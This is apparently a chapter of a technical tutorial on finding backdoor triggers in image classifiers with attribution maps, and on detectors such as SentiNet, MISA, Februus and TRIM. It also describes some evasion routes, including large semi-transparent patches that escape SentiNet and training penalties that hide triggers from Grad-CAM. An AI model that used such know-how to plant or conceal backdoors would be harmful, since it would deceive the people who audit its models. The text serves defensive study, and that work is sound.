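A sticker changes a few hundred pixels in one area, so we can check whether a map highlights the right place. A weak yellow pattern blended over the whole stop sign can cause the same mistake, but there is no particular place for the map to highlight. Abbasi and colleagues warn that detectors tuned to compact, visible patches can fail badly on blended and image-specific triggers, which change the pixels only slightly and can look like ordinary variation between photographs.

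A trigger can be faint without being spread out, as with a 3 × 3 white square at half opacity. A sepia filter is easy to see but covers the whole image. Most of the difficulty in using maps on these triggers comes from the lack of a specific location.

### When every region matters a little

Suppose a blended pattern covers a 224-pixel image and raises the speed-limit logit from 3 to 9, as the yellow square did. A 32-pixel occluder hides 1/49 of the image. If every part of the pattern contributes equally, covering any one block lowers the logit by 6/49, or about 0.12. Covering the lettering in the earlier example lowered the same logit by 3, about 25 times as much. The occlusion map would show the letters and almost none of the trigger.

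The trigger may not show up at all if the network needs only part of the pattern. Let s be the share of the pattern still visible, and let the trigger add

6·min(1, 2s)

to the target logit. Half the pattern is then enough for the full effect. An investigator could hide 24 of the 49 blocks without lowering the trigger's contribution, and by then much of the sign would be gone too. This is the either-suffices rule from the two-pixel example, with 49 parts instead of two.

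*BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports this kind of robustness in pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other programs to use. Losing part of a blended trigger hardly changed the embedding because the trigger covers such a large area. The method therefore masks progressively more of the image and tracks how the embedding changes. The embeddings of triggered images stay tightly clustered early in the masking, while the trigger still works. This pattern can expose a triggered image, but it doesn't identify the pixels responsible.

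Integrated gradients handles redundancy a little better. With the clean twin as baseline, the path adds the pattern gradually, so it includes the stage where adding more of the pattern still changes the output. Each block gets a score of 0.12 whether the network needs the whole pattern or only half of it. But the total is spread over 50,176 pixels, so the average score is 0.00012 per pixel, compared with 0.015 for a sticker 20 pixels wide with the same total effect. Noise too weak to obscure the sticker can easily hide the blended pattern.

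The twin also plays a different part here. With a sticker, using the twin as baseline gave away the outline, since only the pixels under the sticker could score. A blend changes nearly everything, so the map is free to favour some regions over others. It still isn't neutral. For a linear model with weight w_i on pixel value i, a blend at strength 0.2 gives

score_i = 0.2·w_i·(D_i − x_i)

where D is the pattern and x the clean image. Where the photograph already has the same colour as the pattern, the score is 0, even if the network gives that pixel a large weight. The same pattern therefore produces different maps on different photographs.

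An investigator without the twin would have to use another baseline, such as a black image. Each pixel's score then becomes w_i·(0.8x_i + 0.2D_i), which combines the contributions of the sign and the pattern. No threshold can separate them, because they are in the same pixels. Subtracting the twin's map removes the sign's share exactly in this linear model, but that also requires the twin.

### Stripes, warps and filters

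Some triggers can be described compactly, but not pixel by pixel. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests seven attacks, including one that adds a sinusoidal signal, which looks like faint regular stripes, and another that adds a low-frequency disturbance, which varies slowly across the image.

Take a single row of 200 pixels with a cosine wave added to it, running through a whole number of cycles, and suppose the network responds to the amplitude of that wave. The wave adds 6 to the target logit. Integrated gradients from the clean twin gives pixel i a score of

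0.06·cos²(θ_i)

where θ_i is the phase of the wave at that pixel. No score exceeds 0.06, and the map is itself a row of faint stripes. If we describe the same row by its frequencies instead of its pixels, one coefficient gets the entire 6 and the others get 0.

Integrated gradients can be applied to frequencies instead of pixels because the Fourier transform, which converts pixels into frequencies, is linear. A straight path between two images remains a straight path between their frequency coefficients, so completeness still holds. Occlusion also works with frequencies, by removing one, converting back to pixels and running the classifier. Abbasi and colleagues describe defences that check for trigger energy concentrated in certain frequency bands. It is hard to know whether to try pixels, frequencies or another description. Frequencies suit stripes, but they would scatter a small sticker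 over many coefficients.

If a warp moves the edge between a dark sign (brightness 0.2) and the bright sky (0.9) one pixel to the right, one column of pixels changes by 0.7. The pixels inside the sign also move, but each replaces a neighbour of the same brightness, so the values there are unchanged and the scores are 0. The map therefore traces the sign's outline. A viewer would probably conclude that the network was using the sign's shape, as an unpoisoned network should.

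The straight path from the clean image to the warped one also causes a problem. When the warp moves things by several pixels, the midpoint is a double exposure showing every edge twice rather than a half-warped sign, and the network may react to the doubled edges. Increasing the warp gradually along the path would avoid this and keep completeness, but the investigator needs to know the warp.

Filling the occlusion window with pixels from the clean version of a warped image restores the original geometry there, which plain grey can't do. However, lines break along the window's border, and the rest of the image stays warped.

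A sepia filter changes a blue sky a lot and a brown wall hardly at all. With the unfiltered twin as the baseline, the wall scores close to 0 even if the network is responding to the picture's overall brownness, to which the wall contributes as much as anything else. Reducing the filter's strength in steps and recording the logits would be more informative than measuring which pixels mattered.

When a trigger blends the same pattern into every image, a researcher can average the difference maps from many pairs of triggered and clean images. The common pattern remains, while independent noise shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a hundred pairs reduce it tenfold. If the trigger leaves a different trace in every image, averaging removes the traces along with the noise, and the researcher has to interpret each map separately.

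### Scoring a map without a patch

Yang and colleagues included blended and image-specific triggers in BackX, their benchmark for attribution methods. They tested nine methods on three datasets, measuring how much of the trigger each map highlights and how much that part affects the network's output.

The first measure is trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the map's top-ranked pixels. Recall is easy to interpret for a sticker. If 300 of its 400 pixels are top-ranked, recall is 0.75.

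When a trigger covers the whole image, counting the trigger pixels among a map's top-ranked pixels is useless, because the top 10% of any map, even a random one, contains exactly 10% of the trigger. Weighting each pixel by how much the trigger changed it helps somewhat. If four equal regions changed by 40, 30, 20 and 10 brightness levels, a map that ranks the first and third regions highest captures 60 of the 100 units of change in half the image, for a weighted recall of 0.6. For the same share of the image, the best map would score only 0.7, the worst 0.3, and a random one 0.5 on average. The scores of good and bad maps are much closer together than they would be for a sticker.

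Nor are the pixels that changed most always the ones the network uses. BackX therefore also follows two logits together. Undoing the part of the trigger that a map has flagged should lower the target logit and raise the true class's logit. Here are invented results for two maps of a blended trigger, each of which flags a fifth of the image. The flagged pixels get their clean values back, as in the recovery test for patches:

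| Pixels restored | Weighted recall | Stop | Speed limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 9 | Speed limit |
| Top fifth of map A | 0.30 | 7 | 5 | Stop |
| Top fifth of map B | 0.35 | 5.5 | 8 | Speed limit |
| All | 1 | 8 | 3 | Stop |

Map B captures more of the physical change, but map A highlights the pixels that matter to the decision. An investigator would want map A, although choosing by recall alone would favor map B.

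If half the pattern is enough for the full effect, restoring a fifth of the image changes neither logit, even if the map ranked the pixels well. Restoring larger and larger shares can show when the logits begin to change. The comparison should also include randomly chosen pixels, because for an evenly spread trigger, restoring a random fifth may work as well as restoring the top fifth of the best map.

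BackX does not include occlusion, so its results can't show whether a sliding window would beat integrated gradients on blended triggers. Occlusion's good results on visible patches don't indicate how it would perform on blended ones, since one window could cover most or all of a patch.

### Signs and outputs

Yang and colleagues point out that how researchers process attribution scores, and which network output they choose to explain, can distort any comparison of attribution methods. For integrated gradients, Yang and colleagues favour keeping the scores signed and explaining the logits.

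The signs of the scores matter far more for a spread-out trigger than for a sticker. In the earlier example, the blend adds 0.00012 per pixel. If noise randomly adds or subtracts 0.001, it is about eight times as strong as the trigger, so the trigger can't be seen in any single pixel. Summed over a block of 32 × 32 pixels, the trigger's signed scores come to 0.12. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a typical error of 0.001 × √1,024 = 0.032. The trigger's total is nearly four times that error, so it stands out clearly.

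The same sum cannot detect the trigger if it uses absolute values. Half the pixels then score 0.00112 and half score 0.00088, so the average is 0.001 and the block adds up to 1.02, exactly as it would with noise alone. Taking absolute values before smoothing can therefore hide a blended trigger that smoothing the signed scores would have revealed.

This depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. Real attribution noise often follows edges and textures, and then it cancels less well. The trigger's own scores could also differ in sign from place to place.

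The sign of a plain gradient shows whether brightening the pixel would raise the logit, not whether the pixel's present value has raised it. If a trigger works by darkening a pixel, the gradient there is negative even though the pixel has helped the target class. The signs from the two methods therefore measure different things, so keeping both does not treat the methods equally.

### A more visible trigger is not always easier to map

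Yang and colleagues found that the maps did not locate more visible triggers any better than less visible ones. They did not test why.

One possible reason is that integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's change by its average gradient, and training can make up for a smaller change with a larger gradient. If a pixel has to contribute a rise of 6, the average gradient must be 60 when the pattern changes the pixel by 0.1, but only 12 when it changes the pixel by 0.5. The pixel's score is 6 in both cases. People see the change in the pixel, but the map also includes the network's learned sensitivity to that change, which has to be higher for a fainter trigger.

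This argument would hold for networks trained separately at each trigger strength. If someone makes the trigger fainter on one finished network, training can no longer adjust the gradient, and the attributions should fall along with the logit. The argument also doesn't account for noise, which could differ between the networks.

More visible triggers do help with a different task, finding the poisoned images in a training set. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tested small grids and squares blended into images at 10%, 20% or 50% strength. On CIFAR-10, the defence's F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, rose from 56% to 72% and then 92% as the triggers got stronger. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 0% to 9% and then 43%. Two of the three rival defences also improved steadily on both datasets, while the third detected almost nothing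 at any strength.

The defence also extracts the most salient part of the trigger and a mask of the pixels it occupies. In one example on Tiny ImageNet, it outlines the pixels of a 3 × 3 white square blended at 50%. These results don't contradict BackX, because deciding whether an image has been poisoned is a different problem from ranking its pixels, and all of these faint triggers had a definite location.

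### Three triggers in medical images

Medical pictures offer attackers some unusual triggers. In 2021, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, in *Explainability Matters*, had shown that a small black square in the centre of a chest X-ray drew a network's Grad-CAM map towards it. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, compared one trigger that has a location with two that don't:

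- In brain scans without a tumour, they changed every black background pixel from 0 to 1 and labelled the scans "tumour".
- In other tumour-free scans, they shifted the pixels by up to about 10 positions, following a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise. The pattern was the same for every scan.
- In skin photographs, they used pen marks that were already there. They labelled all 335 marked photographs "malignant", although 294 of them showed benign skin.

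The background trigger succeeded on every test image with three network designs, and the other two triggers succeeded 96% of the time on a ResNet-50.

The maps came from plain gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. None of these is integrated gradients or occlusion. One sentence mentions integrated gradients, but the figure it refers to shows input × gradient. Input × gradient is, however, equivalent to integrated gradients with a black baseline and a single step, taken at the full image.

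In the published example for the background trigger, plain gradients marked the background, while input × gradient and Guided Grad-CAM marked other areas. Input × gradient may have missed the background because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which is very small there. If the change from 0 to 1 is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a mid-grey pixel in the brain has 128 times the value of a background pixel, so the background pixel needs a gradient 128 times as large to get the same score. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by this small value, although it handles saturation better.

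Plain gradients also marked part of the background on a scan with a real tumour and no trigger. Nikulins and colleagues interpret this as the network checking for the backdoor. That is plausible, because a gradient shows where a small change would affect the output, and the trigger is a small change to the background. But they show no map from a network trained without poisoned images, so we don't know how much of the background gradients would mark for such a network.

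We can learn more about the trigger from two other observations than from its map. When the network wasn't fully confident, raising the background from 1 to 2 increased its confidence. Rescaling the picture so that its darkest value becomes 0 can remove the trigger completely, unless the attacker leaves one pixel black. Both operations change the whole background at once, so their effects are consistent with a trigger that has no particular location.

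### What the insertion and deletion curves measured

Nikulins and colleagues scored the maps using deletion and insertion curves. For the deletion curve, they removed pixels from each image in the order the map ranked them, 250 at a time, and recorded the network's confidence. For the insertion curve, they started from a baseline image and added the pixels in the same order. They averaged the curves over 25 images for each trigger. A good map normally makes confidence fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

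For the background trigger, the curves from plain gradients showed confidence falling late when pixels were removed and rising gradually when they were added. Nikulins and colleagues still judge that the method did well, explaining that the remaining background was enough to keep the backdoor active. The baseline was all black, so deleting a background pixel restored its clean value of 0, which made deletion a fair way to undo the trigger piece by piece. A redundant trigger would produce this late fall, but so would a poor map that ranked the background last. Deleting background pixels in random order would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include this comparison.

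The curves for the Perlin noise trigger were erratic. Nikulins and colleagues suggest that the trigger is hard to separate from the real features of the brain because it occupies the same pixels. The test may also be at fault, because they used a noise image as the baseline for this trigger. Replacing displaced pixels with noise does not move them back, so the network receives a scan that is still distorted and now also has specks in it.

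All three methods highlighted the pen marks, across different shapes and sizes, as expected for a visible, local trigger. The plain-gradient map was the clearest. The deletion curves are weaker evidence than they seem, because deleted pixels became white and the network classified an entirely white image as malignant with 100% confidence. Deletion therefore moved every photograph towards an image that already received the attacker's chosen label, and insertion started from one. An abrupt change in such a curve may be due as much to the white fill as to the pen mark.

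Nikulins and colleagues used a different baseline for each trigger, choosing the one that performed best. That makes the curves hard to compare across triggers, yet their conclusion that maps detect the background trigger better than the other two depends partly on this comparison. The study gives good evidence that plain gradients can respond to a changed background, but much less about how reliably a map could locate one.

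### An occlusion map without a classifier

In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) applied what they call occlusion to another kind of faint, spread-out change, the alterations made by Glaze and Nightshade. Artists use these tools to alter their pictures almost invisibly, so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong style or the wrong subject. The altered pictures resemble poisoned training images, and the maps look like the occlusion maps described earlier.

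The procedure for making these occlusion maps places a black window over the clean picture, subtracts the protected picture pixel by pixel, and averages the absolute differences over the whole image. It doesn't run a classifier or any other network, so the maps contain no information about a classifier's decision.

The scores also give little information about where the alteration is. Suppose the tool brightens one pixel from 0.80 to 0.82 and another from 0.20 to 0.22. Before the window covers them, both pixels in the original picture differ from the protected picture by 0.02. Covering them raises the differences to 0.82 and 0.22. These increases of 0.80 and 0.20 are the pixels' original brightnesses, so the bright pixel scores four times as high even though the tool changed both by the same amount.

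Martin and colleagues encountered this problem with a picture of a smoothly shaded cube. The maps for Glaze, Nightshade and the two combined were almost identical, and all of them emphasised the cube's lit faces. They acknowledge that lighting can dominate the maps on such pictures, and they subtracted the maps from one another to show the differences between the tools.

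## From a suspicious region to a test of the backdoor

A yellow square that stands out on the map of a misread sign may be a trigger. If it is, it should make the classifier answer "speed limit" for other pictures too, but a map of one picture can't show whether it does.

If removing the square changes the answer back to "stop", as in the recovery test, that is only partial evidence of a backdoor, because covering an ordinary part of an object, such as the face of Zeiler and Fergus's pomeranian, can also change the answer.

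### Pasting the region into other pictures

In the transplant test, the investigator cuts out the region that the map flags, pastes it into clean pictures from other classes, and counts how many of them the classifier now puts in the same class as the suspect picture.

A trigger should determine the network's answer nearly every time, because the network learned from the poisoned images to let the trigger override the rest of the picture. It had no reason to learn this for the letter S from a stop sign, which always appeared with an octagon and three more letters. If the S adds 2 to the stop logit and a picture of a warning sign favours "warning" by 5, the answer stays "warning". The yellow square in the earlier table moved the gap between two logits by 9, which would overturn a lead of 5.

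A large region complicates the count because it may hide the object in the picture underneath. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, control for this by pasting each region twice, first with its real contents and then filled with random noise. For the noise version, they record the network's average confidence. Some invented results for 100 clean pictures show how the two numbers work together:

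| Region pasted | Pictures that take the suspect's answer | Confidence with noise in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 93 | 95% |
| Letter S | 4 | 95% |
| Entire stop sign | 88 | 35% |

The entire sign changes nearly as many of the network's answers as the square does, but noise of the same size also disrupts the network, so much of the sign's effect may come from its size. The square changes the answer while leaving the rest of the picture easy to recognise.

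SentiNet finds its regions with Grad-CAM and keeps everything above 15% of the map's maximum. This mask often includes part of the real object, so SentiNet subtracts masks made for other classes that the network detects in pieces of the picture. It then compares the two numbers with those from clean images and flags pictures whose numbers fall well outside the usual range, so it needs no examples of the trigger.

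On a face-recognition network whose weights an attacker had altered, SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks and raised almost no false alarms. It did worse on a poisoned road-sign network from Gu and colleagues, which classified stop signs with a yellow flower on them as warning signs, catching 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagging 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues suspect that the map for this network was too coarse, so the pasted regions included parts of the sign unrelated to the flower.

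### MISA, step by step

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, start from a finer map and add a check for unusual maps before the transplant. Their detector handles each incoming image as follows:

1. It computes an attribution map for the answer that the network gave.
2. It passes the map to a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary around normal examples without seeing any abnormal ones. The normal examples are 8,000 to about 10,000 maps of clean images.
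3. If the map falls outside the boundary, the detector keeps the pixels whose scores are more than two standard deviations above the map's mean.
4. It pastes those pixels, in their original positions, into 100 randomly chosen clean images from other classes. If at least 50 of them get the suspect image's answer, it reports a trigger.
5. Otherwise, it repeats the procedure at the network's next inner layer, mapping and transplanting neuron outputs instead of pixels. An image counts as clean only if no layer raises an alarm.

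The cut-off in step 3 limits how much of an image the detector can transplant. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean, so the mask never covers more than 20% of the image, however large the trigger is.

The cut-off also gets stricter as the trigger grows. Suppose every trigger pixel in a 32 × 32 image scores v and all other pixels score 0. For a 3 × 3 trigger, the cut-off is about 0.20v, but for an 8 × 8 trigger it is 0.55v. Real scores are uneven, and a trigger pixel with half the typical score would be included in the mask for the small trigger but not for the large one.

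The support vector machine in step 2 is deliberately set to flag too many images, including about 70% of clean ones, so the transplant has to clear most of those. It does this best on MNIST, where the final false-alarm rate is 0.5%, compared with 15% on CIFAR-10, 19% on GTSRB and 27% on Fashion-MNIST.

On 23 traffic-sign networks, Kiourti and colleagues also tried skipping step 2 and transplanting from every image. Detection rose from 97.8% to 99.4%, and false alarms rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. The anomaly detector therefore reduces false alarms somewhat, but the transplant alone would catch nearly all the triggers.

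The paper defines attribution by the integrated gradients formula, but its experiments used DeepSHAP, a related method that passes differences from a baseline back through the layers to approximate Shapley values. The results therefore don't measure how well integrated gradients would do in the same procedure. DeepSHAP also depends on a baseline, and Kiourti and colleagues mostly blame their black baseline for the poor recovery of some grey triggers.

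### Results by trigger type

The experiments covered 409 backdoored networks trained on small images. The table compares using only the pixels with using the inner layers:

| Trigger | Detected from pixels | Detected from inner layers | False alarms, pixels | False alarms, inner layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% | 2.9% | 12.1% |
| 5 × 5 patch | 85.1% | 96.9% | 2.4% | 12.7% |
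| 8 × 8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% | 2.2% | 13.1% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 13.7% |
| Patch with varying pattern and position | 96.4% | 98.5% | 4.5% | 11.3% |
| 9 to 16 scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% | 1.6% | 13.4% |
| Noise over the whole image | 85.4% | 89.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
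| None (network without a backdoor) | – | – | 2.8% | 14.7% |

Detection from pixels works less often as patches grow, as expected given the cut-off. It fails completely for filters and smooth patterns, probably because a few pixels cut from a filtered photograph don't reproduce the filter's effect in another image. Whole-image noise is a surprising exception, since the most strongly scored part of the noise was usually enough to change the classifier's answer in other pictures.

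The detector can succeed on inner layers when it fails on pixels because the network may already have condensed the filter into a few strong neuron outputs, which the detector can copy into another image's calculation. The alarm then points to those neurons, not to a place in the picture. Detection also depends heavily on the layer; in a test on the traffic-sign networks, the detector caught 98.9% of triggered images at one layer and 0.2% at another. A defender without triggered images can't find out in advance which layers work, so MISA tries them all, and each one gives a clean image another chance to set off a false alarm.

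With everything combined, MISA caught 97% of images with fixed triggers and 98.7% of those with varying ones, with false-alarm rates of 15.5% and 13.8%. These figures depend on the 50% threshold, and a stricter one would give fewer false alarms but miss more triggers. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. MISA's AUC was 0.96, so a randomly chosen triggered image has about a 96% chance of scoring as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

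STRIP, an older detector that overlays the suspect image on clean ones and measures how much the classifier's predictions vary, had an AUC of 0.92. The gap in detection looks much bigger at the two methods' default thresholds, where STRIP caught only 26% to 88% of images with fixed triggers, depending on the dataset. But STRIP's default also kept false alarms at or below 3%, so much of the difference comes from the choice of thresholds.

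The last row of the table shows that the inner-layer test flagged 14.7% of images even in networks with no backdoor. For someone investigating a single misread sign, one alarm is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, especially if triggered images are rare.

### Triggers that fail the transplant and features that pass it

A trigger that works only on certain classes can fail the test even if the map outlines it perfectly. In *Februus*, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) trained a face-recognition network with a backdoor meant for 50 of its 170 people. The trigger worked on 97.95% of pictures of those 50, but on at most 17.7% of pictures of anyone else. If an investigator pasted it into pictures drawn evenly from all 170, it would change at most

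(50 × 97.95% + 120 × 17.7%) / 170 ≈ 41%

of the answers, which is below MISA's 50% threshold. Nobody ran this test, but the calculation suggests a simple improvement, which is to count the changed answers separately for each class. An average of 41% looks unremarkable, while 98% in some classes and under 18% in the others would be hard to explain without a backdoor. For a misread stop sign, the first pictures to try are other stop signs.

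Some triggers, including some of Reese and colleagues' polygons, work only in one position, so MISA keeps the pixels in their original position when pasting them into other images. In street photographs, however, a sticker from the middle of one picture may land on the sky in the next. If the backdoor requires the sticker to be on a sign, the investigator has to paste it onto the sign.

The transplant test fails on image-specific triggers because each pattern is meant for one picture. Chou and colleagues list these triggers, and triggers made of several separate pieces, as challenges for SentiNet. If a backdoor needs two yellow squares and the map flags only one, the transplant will fail. If either square is enough, transplanting one will work, even though covering it in the original picture didn't change the classifier's decision.

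Innocent features can also pass the test. In an example from Chou and colleagues, pasting a large enough picture of a real toaster into other photographs makes the network classify them as toasters. The noise control catches some of these cases, but it also helps large malicious patches escape detection. A partly transparent patch covering more than about a third of the picture could escape detection and still fool the network about 90% of the time.

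Keeping pasted regions in their original position makes some of those without a trigger more likely to change the network's prediction. Traffic-sign datasets contain closely cropped signs, so pasting the "80" from one speed-limit sign over the "30" on another may produce a sign that reads 80, in which case the network should change its prediction. Choosing test pictures from classes that look quite different would reduce such cases.

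Passing the test shows that a region can control the network's answer in many pictures. It doesn't show whether the network learned that response from poisoned images or from ordinary training, even when the region is a small, unnatural patch. An attacker can design such a patch, called an adversarial patch, to exploit an untampered network, and SentiNet caught 98.5% of the successful ones with the same transplant test.

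### Removing what the map flags

Other defences use the map to repair the image. Februus, built by Doan and colleagues, makes a Grad-CAM map of every incoming picture, cuts out the region where the map exceeds a set brightness, and fills the hole with an inpainting network. The classifier then classifies the repaired image. The inpainting network learns from unlabelled clean images. The defender chooses the largest cut that lowers accuracy on labelled clean images by less than two percentage points.

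On four datasets, this lowered the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Most clean pictures keep their correct label even after losing the region that the map ranks highest, so a changed label after this kind of repair is informative. If the hole is left unfilled, accuracy can drop by as much as 10%.

Februus assumes that the trigger fits inside the region it removes and that enough of the object remains to reconstruct the rest. A trigger covering a quarter of a traffic-sign image succeeded only 1.93% of the time after the repair, but the network classified 80.6% of the repaired images correctly. For the backdoor limited to 50 people, the attack success rate fell from 97.95% to 15.24%. Removal can therefore work on a trigger that would probably fail if transplanted to another image, because removal tests the trigger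 on the image where it already works.

The two map-based approaches report different results on how well Grad-CAM finds triggers. Kiourti and colleagues replaced their own maps with Grad-CAM on one traffic-sign network, and detection fell from 100% to 70.7%. In an example picture, Grad-CAM marked clean features and missed the main part of the trigger. This result covers only one network and comes from the developers of a competing method, but it is a reason to check which region the map highlights before trusting the repair.

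Both methods also assume that the attacker hasn't trained the network to hide the trigger from the map. Doan and colleagues tried to hide it by adding a training penalty for bright Grad-CAM maps on poisoned images. A small penalty made almost no difference, while a large one reduced both clean accuracy and attack success and lowered the network's confidence to below 20%. Kiourti and colleagues argue that hiding the trigger from MISA would be similarly difficult, but leave a full test to future work.

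Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) average many maps in *AntidoteRT* because a single map can be noisy. They start with a labelled test set that includes a few triggered images, and train a decision tree to find patterns of neuron outputs that separate misclassified images from correctly classified ones. For each pattern that indicates misclassification, they average the matching images' maps, which they make with GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. They scale this average and the average map for correctly classified images to the same total, then subtract the map for correctly classified images.

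The subtraction removes areas that matter to most predictions, such as the middle of a traffic sign, and leaves areas that matter mainly to the mistakes. This has a similar effect to subtracting the clean twin's map, but doesn't require twins. When a new image fits one of the patterns, AntidoteRT takes the pixels ranked highest in the stored difference map, sets them to a neutral value such as zero in the new image, and classifies the image again.

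This repair uses a fixed list of pixels, so it relies on the trigger staying in one place. If a 3 × 3 patch can appear anywhere in a 32 × 32 image, it covers any given pixel away from the edges in only 1% of images, so it barely shows in the average map. Setting pixels to zero would also leave a black trigger unchanged. The method also requires triggered images with known true labels, although an investigator who has already collected several misread signs could supply them.

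### Two defences from 2026

More recent defences test the image directly instead of using attribution maps. *BackdoorIDS*, the progressive-masking method from March 2026, protects vision encoders, which may not produce the class scores used to compute such maps. It divides each image into 256 patches and hides them in random order, recording the embeddings until three quarters of the patches are hidden.

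A clustering program uses the average distance between the first five embeddings as its scale. The embeddings of a clean image should form one cluster, and those of a triggered image two or more, because the embedding changes sharply when masking disables the trigger. Across five backdoored encoders, this method detected between 82.75% and 97% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones.

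The method needs no clean images or knowledge of the trigger, but it assumes that the trigger dominates the embedding and then abruptly stops working as patches are hidden. A trigger that weakened gradually with each hidden patch might leave no gap between clusters. Coarser masking, with 64 larger patches, reduced false alarms on one encoder from 25.8% to 6.7%, but also reduced detection from 95.8% to 86.4%. Neither setting identifies a region for an investigator to transplant.

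In September, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) introduced TRIM in *Beyond Small Patches*. TRIM finds regions with what is essentially an occlusion test whose windows follow the shapes in the picture. A segmentation program divides the image into regions, and TRIM ignores any that cover more than a quarter of the image. It repaints the others one at a time and checks whether the classifier's label changes. Finally, it repaints all the regions that changed the label at once and classifies the result.

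In one example, a yellow square made a network label a photograph of a cassette player as a tench. Repainting the player's door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and three other things did not change the label, but repainting the square changed it to "cassette player".

On CIFAR-10, TRIM lowered the average attack success rate of 3 × 3 triggers from 97.9% to 3.8%, and that of 7 × 7 triggers from 97.0% to 1.1%. Clean accuracy was about 86% in both tests. Even a 7 × 7 patch covers less than 5% of a 32 × 32 image. The tests also included blended triggers, but these were apparently faint 3 × 3 patches, so the results don't show whether TRIM could handle a pattern blended over the whole image. TRIM did less well on triggers that change with each image, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time.

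Repainting one region at a time can miss redundant triggers, just as a small occluder can, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that it can miss interacting triggers for this reason. When they put two triggers in each image, the attack success rate still fell from 91.6% to 3.5%, so removing one trigger was apparently often enough to change the label.

TRIM's settings also need care. On a set of ImageNet photographs, clean accuracy was 79.1% without TRIM and between 24.9% and 78.5% with it, depending on the settings. A region that changes the label may be part of the object, and TRIM relies mainly on its size limit to avoid repainting such regions. A transplant could help distinguish a trigger from part of the object, but it requires clean pictures, which TRIM's intended users do not have.

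## How far a map can be trusted as evidence

A bright spot on the yellow square in a map of the misread stop sign is evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that the spot would be less likely to appear without one. If the map would mark a yellow square on any sign with any network, an investigator learns nothing about this network from the spot.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the spot with a backdoor divided by the chance of seeing it without one. The odds of a backdoor after looking at the map are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. If the spot appears 80% of the time with a backdoor and 40% of the time without one, seeing it doubles the odds.

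### When most images are clean

The same arithmetic applies to a detector that flags suspicious images by their maps. Suppose 1% of incoming images carry a trigger, and the detector flags 90% of those but also 10% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged images (about 8%) are triggered. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds that an image is triggered from 1:99 to 1:11. The flag is much better for ruling images out, since only about one in 900 unflagged images is triggered. For half of the flagged images to be triggered, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.9%.

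A detector that catches more triggered images can still give less reliable alarms. On 3 × 3 patches, adding the inner layers raised MISA's detection rate from 93.6% to 99.4%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 2.9% to 12.1%. If 1% of images are triggered, about 25% of the pixel-only version's alarms are correct, compared with about 8% for the version with inner layers.

If a second test with the same error rates were run only on the flagged images, it would keep 81 triggered images and 99 clean ones, so 45% of the images still flagged would contain the trigger. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Errors in two gradient maps of the same picture are probably related, so a transplant test should add more evidence than a second gradient map.

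An investigator also usually starts with a misread image rather than a random one. If the network misreads 90% of triggered signs and 2% of clean ones, a misread sign has a 31% chance of being triggered before anyone examines its map, and a flag would raise that to 80%. The 80% is probably too high, because the 10% false-alarm rate covers all clean images, and maps of misread clean images may look odd more often.

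### Maps from a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has no backdoor, so its maps show what a method produces from the picture alone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks, including one for ImageNet photographs, with random values block by block, starting at the output end, and compared the new maps with the originals after each step. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

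Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. The researchers noted that these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, the baseline that most methods failed to beat on visible patches.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results when the classifier's weights were randomised. The outline of a bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With signed scores, the correlation between the original and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

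The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by x_i − x'_i, a factor that doesn't depend on the network. With a black baseline, this factor is just the channel value. The channel values add up to 250 for the red sign pixel from earlier (180, 30, 40) and 475 for the yellow sticker pixel (255, 220, 0). If a random network's average gradients are equally large everywhere, the yellow pixel's absolute scores will add up to 1.9 times as much on average, so the sticker would stand out on an absolute-value map even though the network had learned nothing.

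### The dispute over the random-weight test

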